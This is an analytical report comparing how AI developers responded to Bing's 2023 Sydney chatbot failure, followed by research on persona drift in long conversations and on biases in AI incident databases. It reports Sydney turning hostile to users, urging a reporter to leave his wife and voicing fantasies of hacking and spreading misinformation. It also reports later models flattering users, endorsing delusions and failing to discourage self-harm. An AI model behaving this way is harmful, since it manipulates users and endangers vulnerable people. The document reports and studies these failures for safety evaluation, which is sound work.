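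The screening also excludes a well-known ChatGPT bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats in March 2023. Judging whether rivals avoided it would require evidence that they had checked their own systems for a similar fault, and a company that checks and finds nothing has little reason to say so publicly. Outsiders cannot test for it themselves, because such a bug may appear for only a few hours under unusual conditions. Without internal company documents, every rival that has not reported a similar bug belongs under "unknown".

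The other is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018. Evidence of rivals' conduct would have to come from documented changes to their software or their rules for safety drivers. Without those, a clean safety record would rate as absence only, and it would be very weak evidence even of that kind. Drivers in the United States at the time killed roughly one pedestrian per 500 million miles, so a rival whose test cars were exactly as dangerous as ordinary traffic could drive ten million miles and still have a 98 percent chance of killing nobody.

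## What rivals changed after Microsoft's Sydney chatbot

The breakdown of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 is the best-known failure that rivals may have avoided. It is also easier to study than most because Microsoft published a diagnosis and a fix within ten days of launch, Google released a competing chatbot a month later, and reporters looked for the same behavior in Google's product.

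### Ten days in February

Microsoft announced the chatbot, code-named Sydney, on 7 February and opened it to a limited group of testers. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Some testers soon found that it could become hostile. When one user turned out to be a journalist, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot* reports that the chatbot called a student who had tweeted its internal rules a "threat to my security and privacy".

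The most famous conversation was with Roose, who spent two hours with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. When he asked about its "shadow self", a Jungian term for the hidden side of a personality, its replies described hacking computers and spreading misinformation. The chatbot then said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

To classify rivals, we need the date the failure became public. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the early coverage. Ars Technica, a technology site, reported on 14 February that the chatbot had lost its mind over one of the site's own articles, and Roose's column followed on 16 February. Willison also links to a forum post of 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained that "Sidney", a secret preview of the Bing chatbot, was misbehaving. That post was technically the first public disclosure, but it seems to have drawn little attention,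 so rivals could hardly have learned from it. Mid-February is therefore the fairer starting date.

### Microsoft's diagnosis and its turn cap

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February blog post about the first week of testing, that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or let users provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It suspected that this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

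Two days later, in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft imposed a turn cap of 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the text of the old one. Microsoft explained that most users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

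One percent is a lot for a search engine, since it means 10,000 long conversations in every million. A spokesperson also told Fortune that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so about one in ten had 15 or more.

Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that, on the same day, Microsoft apparently stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. This restriction applied regardless of a conversation's length. Several of the worst exchanges had involved the chatbot's own rules or nature, which a user could raise in the first message.

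Microsoft had not been testing long conversations internally, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). The company said it was running a limited preview to find such unusual uses. That is a reasonable defense of previews, but this one covered 169 countries.

### How Microsoft loosened the cap

The cap made the chatbot nearly useless for jobs such as coding, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Microsoft promised to bring back longer chats and raised the limit four days after setting it, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported. Executives confirmed most of the later increases on Twitter. Neowin covered the early March increases in *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and *Bing Chat increases individual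 chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023), and Okemwa (2023) covered the June increase in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The increase to 20 turns matters most because Microsoft had said the trouble arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. By the end of March, the cap allowed conversations as long as those that had gone wrong, so it could not have prevented another Sydney after that.

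By then, Microsoft had made changes aimed at the causes. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system that helped the model distinguish between the user's words, search results and its own earlier replies, which addresses the confusion Microsoft had diagnosed. Microsoft also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" styles, so that the tone depended less on what they typed.

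gHacks took the increase to 8 turns as a sign that the tagging worked. It may have, but Microsoft was also under pressure from annoyed users, and its tests were not long. Tech Newsday reports that the company tried out the increase to 20 turns over a weekend.

### Why a cap leaves the cause in place

Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds a language model the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model predicts a plausible continuation. At the second turn, the instructions may make up most of that text, but by the fortieth, most of it is what the user and the chatbot have written to each other. If the chatbot's last ten replies were wounded and clingy, another such reply is a likely continuation.

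A turn cap stops that text from building up, and clearing the old conversation removes what has already built up. Neither changes the model, which would produce the same sort of reply if given the same forty turns. Limits on truck drivers' hours similarly prevent some crashes without making drivers less prone to fatigue.

The protection therefore lasts only as long as the cap does. It is also incomplete, because a model can copy a hostile user's tone in a short conversation too. Like Google's block on the word "gorilla", a cap covers only the product that has it and hides what the software would otherwise do.

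### Google launches Bard

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 32 days after Microsoft imposed its cap. Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote in the launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation "to try to keep interactions helpful and on topic". They did not mention Bing or Sydney.

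Google capped the number of turns in a Bard conversation but would not disclose the limit. *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, puts it at a handful of turns, to be adjusted as users gave feedback. The article connects the cap to Bing, noting that many of its weirder replies had come at the end of long exchanges. Google did not make that connection in its own post.

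Liedtke (2023), in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, spent several hours with Bard for the Associated Press, saw none of the disturbing behavior, and wrote that it seemed "deliberately tame" most of the time. *Google Bard avoids the critical flaws of Bing Chat*, a Digital Trends review, reports that Bard swapped the prices of two graphics cards but accepted the reviewer's correction, whereas Bing had argued relentlessly with the same reviewer. A Google employee who had tested Bard told Vox that it would say false things but "doesn't go off the rails".

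Bard produced something close to Roose's "shadow self" material. Smithsonian magazine reports that Bard, in a conversation with a Bloomberg reporter, speculated that its dark side would want to make people suffer, then immediately added that it did not really want this. Bard therefore repeated Sydney's failure if that means voicing dark fantasies, but not, as far as these testers could tell, if it means turning hostile to a user or trying to win the user's love. Bard wrote a love poem for the Associated Press reporter, but he had asked for a Shakespearean sonnet.

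The cap limits how much these tests can show. Testers who spent several hours with Bard must have had a series of short conversations, and nobody outside Google could have had the two-hour exchange that Roose had with Bing. The Digital Trends reviewer did not notice a strict limit, presumably because the conversations ended before reaching it. The tests are therefore decent evidence that the event did not happen, but almost no evidence of what Bard would have written at the fortieth turn.

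It is unclear when Google dropped the cap. Google's release notes for Bard, which it renamed Gemini in February 2024, do not mention the cap in any entry between May 2023 and early March 2024. In July 2023 Google let users return to old conversations, explaining that good ideas can take "multiple hours or days". That feature would have been of little use with a limit of a few turns, so Google had probably raised or removed the cap by then. Without knowing when the cap ended, we can't tell how much of Bard's good record was due to it.

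### Did Google learn from Sydney?

The best evidence that Google was responding to Sydney is its cap on conversation length. Such a limit is unusual in a chatbot, and Microsoft had just adopted one for much the same stated purpose, so coincidence is less likely than it would be for many other changes. Google's cap therefore counts as a matching change, the middle of the three grades of evidence. It does not reach the higher grade, stated learning, because Google never gave Sydney as the reason.

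The dates of Google's instructions to its staff undercut them as further evidence of Sydney's influence. In February Google asked employees to improve Bard by rewriting its bad answers. *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* (Goodwin) quotes the guidelines, which told employees to keep an "unopinionated, neutral tone" and not to describe Bard as a person, imply emotion or claim human-like experiences. These rules seem to address Sydney's failures, a parallel that 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* pointed out at the time.

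But Entrepreneur's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard's Bad Responses After 'Botched' Rollout* dates the email to a Wednesday, which was 15 February, one day after the Ars Technica article and one day before Roose's column. Someone at Google could have added a line about emotions overnight, but the company could equally have written the guidelines before it knew anything about Sydney. It also had an older reason to avoid the subject, the 2022 claim that LaMDA, the model behind Bard, was sentient. The instructions are therefore weak evidence that Google was responding to Sydney.

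Google had other reasons to be careful. In February, its market value fell by $100 billion after a promotional clip showed Bard making a factual error. Liedtke put Google's advertising business, which an erratic chatbot could endanger, at more than $220 billion a year, and noted that Microsoft, which earned more from licensing software, could take more risk. ChatGPT may also have influenced Bard's manner. Digital Trends thought the two were similar, and ChatGPT had been a huge success since November 2022.

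These reasons explain a cautious, bland chatbot better than they explain a cap on conversation length, since ending a conversation after a few turns does little for accuracy. Cost is a more serious alternative explanation, because the model has more text to process at each turn as a conversation grows. Google did not mention cost, but companies seldom do when announcing a free product. Sydney probably influenced Google's cap, but it may have had little to do with Bard's personality.

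### The other rivals

Roose's February 2024 column is the broadest check on other companies' chatbots. He had tested dozens of them over the year, hoping to find something with Sydney's spark, and wrote that "nothing has come close". His failure to find the behavior is stronger evidence of its absence because he wanted to find it. However, he was looking for an edgy personality, and he did not describe holding two-hour conversations with each product to see whether it drifted.

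Roose was also writing about his own influence. He called his original column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write, and he blamed the backlash to it for making chatbots dull. But he gave other reasons too. The big developers sell to corporate clients, who will not tolerate outbursts, and they fear regulators, bad press and lawsuits. They had made their chatbots predictable with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI had said ChatGPT was trained this way when it launched, before Sydney, so that part of the explanation does not depend on Sydney.

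The table covers 2023 and the first weeks of 2024. It defines the failure narrowly, as a chatbot turning hostile to a user or professing love in a long conversation, against its developer's intentions.

| Rival | What is known | Outcome | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, later Gemini) | Cap at launch; several press tests | Avoidance | Matching change |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On sale before Sydney; Roose found it bland | Avoidance, on a thin check | Absence only |
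| Anthropic (Claude) | Roose found it bland | Avoidance, on a thin check | Absence only |
| Meta (celebrity characters) | Roose found them useless | Avoidance, on a thin check | Absence only |
| xAI (Grok) | Marketed as sassy; Roose found it tame | Avoidance, on a thin check | Absence only |
| Replika and Character.AI | Businesses built on personality | Unknown | None |

OpenAI is an unusual rival because its own model powered Sydney. It presumably knew more about the failure than the newspapers did, so its good behavior tells us little about whether companies learn from public disclosures. In the week of Roose's first column, OpenAI also announced that users would be able to customize ChatGPT, including in ways that others would strongly disagree with. That does not look like a full retreat. Grok, which Musk's company launched after Sydney and marketed for its attitude, fits Roose's story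 of a general retreat even less well.

Replika and Character.AI make chatbots that people use for companionship. Their customers may want a chatbot to say it loves them, so such a statement cannot count as a failure without evidence of what the developers intended.

The closest thing to a rival saying it learned from Sydney is a rumor. Roose heard that engineers at one technology company had listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for an upcoming release. If true, this would show that a rival had made avoiding Sydney's behavior a design requirement. But Roose did not name the company or his source, so the rumor cannot raise any company's grade in the table.

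The limited checks are more persuasive here than they would be for most products, because millions of people were trying chatbots after February 2023 and a reporter who got a major one to declare its love would have had a story. A failure as lurid as Sydney's at Google or Anthropic would probably have reached the press, so it is reasonable to conclude that the major rivals avoided the narrow failure in 2023 and early 2024. The evidence that they did so because of Sydney is good for one safeguard at one company. For the other companies, it is mostly Roose's judgment.

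## Whether persona drift in long conversations came back

Microsoft's turn cap kept conversations short without changing what the model would do in long ones, so the weakness behind Sydney could return once people held longer conversations with chatbots. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, point out that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at once, so early messages dropped out after a handful of exchanges. This limit was in effect an unintended turn cap. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, could take in about 30 times as much, which made long conversations easy.

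In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might, for example, point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had prompted the post, which did not mention Sydney. But OpenAI's model had powered Sydney, and Microsoft had blamed long conversations for Sydney's behavior two and a half years earlier.

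OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) that, in its own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases where a user might harm someone else. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. A 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 40 percent safe responses to 60 percent, or from 60 percent to 90 percent.

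The same update introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. Microsoft had protected users by clearing old text, but OpenAI now keeps some earlier context because a request that seems harmless by itself may look different after signs of distress.

### Persona drift inside a model

Researchers had observed persona drift, a chatbot's gradual loss of its trained character, for some time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that a version of Meta's Llama 2 drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, a team partly from Anthropic, found a way to measure drift inside a model.

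The researchers used three models that anyone can download and inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model works out each next word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers looked for the direction in that space that separates the model's usual character from other characters.

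1. They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and asked each character the same 240 questions under five versions of its instructions. One question asked how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work.
2. An AI judge discarded the answers in which the model had not really taken on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a point for each character.
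3. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played characters from the point for the model's ordinary self. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis.

The axis closely matches the main way the characters differed. In all three models, fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards lay toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The model's ordinary self was close to the consultants' end.

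Researchers can then track a model's position on the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. All three models tested stayed near their usual character when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users were not trying to trick them. The messages that moved them furthest included disclosures of emotional distress and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

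Roose's conversation with Sydney fits this pattern because he asked about its "shadow self". Microsoft's rule against the chatbot discussing itself may therefore have addressed a cause of the trouble more directly than the turn cap did.

Conversation length mattered less than one might expect. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A long conversation still gives the user more chances to send the kind of message that causes drift, and the chatbot's earlier replies influence what the user writes next.

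Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After a series of practical questions, it returned to its usual range and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

A model that leaves its usual character is not necessarily dangerous. Playing an angel moved a model about as far along the axis as playing a demon, but the model gave more harmful answers to the next question after playing the demon. Across all the characters, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often its next answer was harmful.

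Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one stage of processing, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and τ is the minimum position allowed. Suppose τ is 10 and v has length 1. A model at position 12 is unaffected, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For a model at position 7, the formula adds three units of v, which brings it up to 10.

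Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering average performance on tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. That figure comes from prompts that told Qwen and Llama to play a harmful character, and the researchers chose the capping settings partly by how well they worked on those prompts. The evidence on gradual drift is a few conversations that they replayed with and without capping. In one, the user's family was worried about the user's growing belief that Qwen was conscious. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," when it was not capped, but responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion when it was.

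These results show that drift can cause this kind of failure in the three models tested. They are smaller and simpler than the models behind the most popular chatbots, and AI models simulated most of the users.

### The same long conversation for every model

To compare developers, researchers need to put their models through the same conversations. Nicholls and colleagues used one long conversation. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked for 116 turns with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Instant, which increasingly went along with him and claimed to be conscious.

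The researchers gave five other models new messages from Lee in which he proposed, for example, stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Each model received either none of the earlier history, its first 50 turns or all 116. The history was presented as if the model had written the chatbot's side. Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risky and for safe behavior, without knowing which model had written each one.

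The models fell into two groups. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 for risk and below 0.7 for safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant averaged below 0.3 for risk and above 2.3 for safety.

Adding history affected the two groups in opposite ways. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 with 50 turns, and Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Both models treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. Claude often interrupted the story, admitted that it had encouraged him and urged him to talk to other people.

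Claude's safety score worsened to 2.47 with the full history, and in a few replies it accepted part of the delusion to argue against a harmful act. In one reply, it took up the name Anima, which the earlier chatbot had adopted.

The design keeps the comparison fair, but it tests how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, not whether the model would have let it go wrong. It covers one fictional man, with a single reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history. The conversation also grew stranger as it grew longer, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

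*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, selected from real conversations supplied by 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The model under test wrote its own reply to each user message, and another AI model checked that reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion.

Moore and colleagues sorted the behaviors into five groups. In four of them, including delusion and flattery, every model did better than the chatbots in the original transcripts. The exception was discouraging harm, which the original chatbots did in 25 percent of the relevant replies and GPT-4 Turbo, for example, in only 13 percent. The original chatbots endorsed a delusion in 85 percent of the replies checked for that behavior, more than any model in the test. Much of this apparent progress comes from selection bias, because Moore and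 colleagues picked those parts of the transcripts for how common the behavior was in them. When they ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same messages, it endorsed a delusion only 37 percent of the time. GPT-4o's rerun is therefore a better baseline than the transcripts for judging newer models.

To test the effect of length, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations before each selected stretch. With 350 messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. They ran this test only on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so it shows that a relatively strong model got worse, but the result cannot be used to rank developers.

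The increase is also less precise than it looks. The self-harm material came from six people, and the two percentages do not cover exactly the same conversations, because the longer test could use only stretches with at least 350 earlier messages. The 30 percent also includes some harmless replies, because not every reply in such a conversation needs to repeat a warning.

GPT-5.4 got worse with added history, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved. The most likely explanation is that the added history made the danger much clearer only in the GPT-5.2 test. A single message about living in a simulation could be philosophy or fiction, but 50 turns of history made it clear that Lee was in trouble. In the DelusionEval conversations, the selected stretch usually already contained signs of danger, so 350 earlier messages added much more text without making the danger much clearer.

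Neither study let the models create their own histories, but *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) did. An AI model played four people, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, who became increasingly attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns. The study tested eight models from four developers in 800 conversations, including controls without this growing attachment. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

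When the user pressed for attachment, dependence and a belief in the chatbot's humanity all at once, scores for Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models rose steadily with each turn. Scores for GPT-5 and the two Claude models stayed flat or fell. Models from the same developer resembled each other more than they resembled similarly sized models from other developers, which suggests the difference comes from how developers train them.

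Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge and also played the user, so Claude's good result calls for some caution. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order. But the worst model's average score was 7.1 times the best model's in Claude's scoring and only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. The judges also disagreed in 10 of 24 planned comparisons about whether the pressure had made a significant difference. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

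The table shows the results for comparable models. The three measures are different, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

| Developer | Average risk, 0 to 3 (Nicholls and colleagues) | Replies endorsing a delusion (Moore and colleagues) | Encouraging attachment, 0 to 3 (Singh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.51; GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12 | GPT-4o: 37%; GPT-5.4: 1% | GPT-5: 0.40 |
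| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.26 | Claude Opus 4.7: 12% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.60 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 32% | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 1.91 | Grok 4.20: 62% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82 |

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing developers with their data because the models came out at different times. Still, all three studies found that the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted much better than those from Google and xAI. The studies differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic did best.

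A smaller audit is a reason for caution about all such numbers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, the interface for programmers. An AI model played the user, and two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, and the results for GPT-5 through the API reversed between August and October 2025.

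Nicholls and colleagues used an API, so their scores may differ from what app users would see. The audit covers only OpenAI's models, but it supports the claim that training changes can help. On the website, GPT-5 encouraged delusions less than GPT-4o did, although it still averaged nearly one instance of flattery or undue agreement per reply.

The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026. Developers have since replaced many of them, so the table may not apply to the chatbots they offer today.

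### Did Sydney's failure recur?

The answer depends on whether the original failure is described by the visible event or by its cause. The same choice determined the count of repeats for shared chats in search results.

The visible event in February 2023 was a chatbot becoming hostile to some users and telling one, unprompted, that it loved him. None of these studies reports such hostility. The failing models instead agreed with people who needed someone to disagree with them. Two other studies suggest that current chatbots don't tend to drift toward hostility.

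- *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes conversations of 100 turns in which three models had instructions to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic ones generally became less hostile over time and the cold ones became warmer, so they drifted back toward their usual manner.
- Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, report that Microsoft changed Bing within weeks so that users could no longer bring out the Sydney character. Sydney's writings spread online and entered the training data of later models, which can imitate the character when told "You are Sydney". A chatbot that plays Sydney on request is following an instruction, so this does not count as a repeat.

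A recurrence of Sydney's declaration of love is harder to rule out. In DelusionEval conversations chosen for romantic content, Grok 4.20 expressed romantic interest in 72 percent of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 21 percent. In a longer, 36-turn trial, Singh and colleagues saw an older Grok model call the simulated user "my beloved" and pledge its devotion. But that simulated user had been pressing for a bond, and the DelusionEval histories usually contained a romance in which another chatbot had already taken part. Sydney declared its love to a married reporter who had not sought it. Part of the event has therefore recurred in a milder form, but the full event has not.

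The other reading defines the failure by its cause, which is that a chatbot did not keep its trained character through a long conversation. Sydney became hostile and GPT-4o became credulous, but both stopped acting like careful assistants as their conversations went on. On this reading, the failure recurred in GPT-4o and in Google's Gemini models, and OpenAI acknowledged the weakness. Claude and the newer GPT models show it much less.

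The most serious of three objections to this reading is that nobody can confirm that drift caused Sydney's behavior. Microsoft's own diagnosis suggests that it did, but Milička and Bednářová attribute the character to an unusually long and strange set of instructions, probably combined with flawed training and a poor method of choosing words. The versions of the model that Bing ran are no longer available, so researchers cannot measure their position on anything like the Assistant Axis.

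Another objection is that some rivals' chatbots fail without a long conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast was riskier with no conversation history than Claude was after 116 turns. But Grok also got worse from turn to turn in tests by Singh and colleagues, so drift may add to a problem that is there from the start.

The last objection is that an overly agreeable chatbot may be showing its trained character rather than drifting from it. Nicholls and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a particularly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. However, they tested an earlier version, and in their data flattery did not rise and fall with the risky behaviors, which suggests that a tendency to flatter is not the whole explanation.

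These failures are probably repeats, because every model that did badly came out after Sydney's failure in February 2023. ChatGPT is older than that, but its original memory was too short to hold a conversation of this length. The table applies both readings to the four developers.

| Developer | By visible event: hostility or unprompted love | By cause: losing the trained character in long conversations |
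|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoidance, on a thin check | Repeat in GPT-4o, much weaker in later models |
| Anthropic | Avoidance, on a thin check | Mostly avoidance, with some lapses |
| Google | Avoidance, on a thin check | Repeat |
| xAI | Avoidance, on a thin check | Probable repeat |

The check in the middle column is weak because none of these studies tried to make a chatbot hostile. Their simulated users were lonely, deluded or affectionate, whereas several of Sydney's targets had argued with it or asked about its rules. Someone could repeatedly send current chatbots Roose's messages and those of the users Sydney threatened. If a rival's chatbot became hostile to the user, or pursued a user who had changed the subject, the claim that the event did not recur would be wrong for that developer.

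Long conversations would not be the cause if a model endorsed delusions as often in its first reply as in its hundredth, with the same warning signs in view. The claim of a shared cause would also fail if a commercial model stayed in its normal range on the Assistant Axis while it encouraged a delusion. For closed models such as GPT and Gemini, only the developers can measure this, because outsiders cannot see the activations.

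## Why published records can overcount or undercount repeats

Most people who judge how often AI developers repeat each other's failures rely on incident databases, news stories or their memory of the news. These sources omit far more failures than they include. Repeats look more common than they are if the sources mostly omit failures that rivals avoided, and less common if they mostly omit minor repeats.

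### How a failure reaches a database

A failure must pass several filters before it appears in a public database. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six, and four of them are enough to trace how a failure enters the record.

1. *Detection*: someone notices the harm. A borrower who is refused a loan rarely learns that a credit-scoring model marked down everyone with the same postal code.
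2. *Attribution*: someone recognizes that an AI system caused it. The borrower may blame the bank's staff or the economy.
3. *Recording*: someone writes it down, and the record survives.
4. *Capture*: the database picks up the record.

The paper also has filters for whether the record reaches someone who reports it and whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. Both are part of capture in a broad sense.

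Because a failure has to pass every filter to reach the database, modest differences in the chance of passing each one multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one failure has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the four filters and another has a 50 percent chance. The first reaches the database 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴) and the second 6 percent (0.5⁴). The first is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter, but more than ten times as likely to end up in the database.

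Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers to be the most likely to enter the record, especially when AI is obviously responsible. Their example, an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and prompts a company statement, closely matches Sydney. Bias cases that come to light through lawsuits have a moderate chance of being recorded. The credit-scoring model has a low chance, particularly outside the English-speaking world, because no single victim can afford to pursue the matter and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. If a second lender then bought a similar model and repeated the failure, that would go unrecorded too.

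Which incidents get recorded also depends on a small number of people and some technical choices. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some run searches.

The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event, but the software processes only four days of news at a time. An article that appears later can become a separate entry, so a single failure may look as if it happened twice. The AI Incident Database sometimes files several related events under one title because the press covered them as one story, which could hide a repeat.

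### What database studies report about their samples

Researchers who analyze these databases give much the same warnings as the people who keep them. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They concluded that the database could not be used to map AI failures in general, because the media favor surprising or controversial events, contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report, and nearly all the articles are in English.

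Richards and colleagues' data include seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by sound. The product may keep failing, but they point out that a small team of database editors submitted many of the reports, so some of the repetition may come from the editors' interest in the subject.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so harm that builds up over months is unlikely to appear. With persona drift, for example, a chatbot that slowly deepens a user's dependence produces no single event to report until something terrible happens. Several developers could have this failure for a year without either database recording it.

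*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared some of them with companies' filings to the American securities regulator. The researchers caution that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Their comparison covers only the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies with filings from before and after the event, and five companies account for 76 percent of the incidents it covers. It leaves out Anthropic, TikTok, X and OpenAI. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any filing company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

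The study also shows that the databases often lack a date needed to count repeats. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents (46 percent), the records lacked the date when the harm began, so the researchers used the database's listing date instead. This did not change their conclusions, but a listing date cannot show whether a failure was a repeat or was already present.

### Why a repeat is easier to notice than an avoided failure

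Political scientists have long known that choosing cases by their outcome can produce false conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes tested the theory that repressing labor unions helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan and found repression there. When Geddes added developing countries that had grown slowly, the relationship largely disappeared.

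Someone who studies only repeated AI failures can mistake a condition common to all companies for the cause. Every company in the sample had a chance to learn from a rival's failure and repeated it anyway. These companies may all have lacked a shared incident record, for example, but so did the companies that avoided the failure.

Memory is selective in a similar way. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 participants were asked which sex was more numerous, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

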